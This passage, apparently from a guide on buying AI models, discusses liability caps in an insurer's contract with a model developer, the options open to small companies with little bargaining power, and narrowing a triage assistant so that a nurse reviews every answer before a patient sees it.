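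Liability will probably be the hardest term to agree on. Suppose the insurer pays the developer $2 million a year, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If a fault in the model injures someone and the settlement is $8 million, the insurer has to pay the other $6 million. It might accept that in return for a lower price, but it should do so knowingly and buy insurance for the difference.

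A small company may have no power to negotiate these terms with a large developer. It can look for another developer that offers better ones, or run a model whose weights it can download. Downloading the model gives the company complete control over versions, but there may be nobody to warn it about newly discovered faults. If neither option works, the company should narrow the product until it can be safe without those terms. For the triage assistant, that could mean sending every answer to a nurse before the patient sees it.
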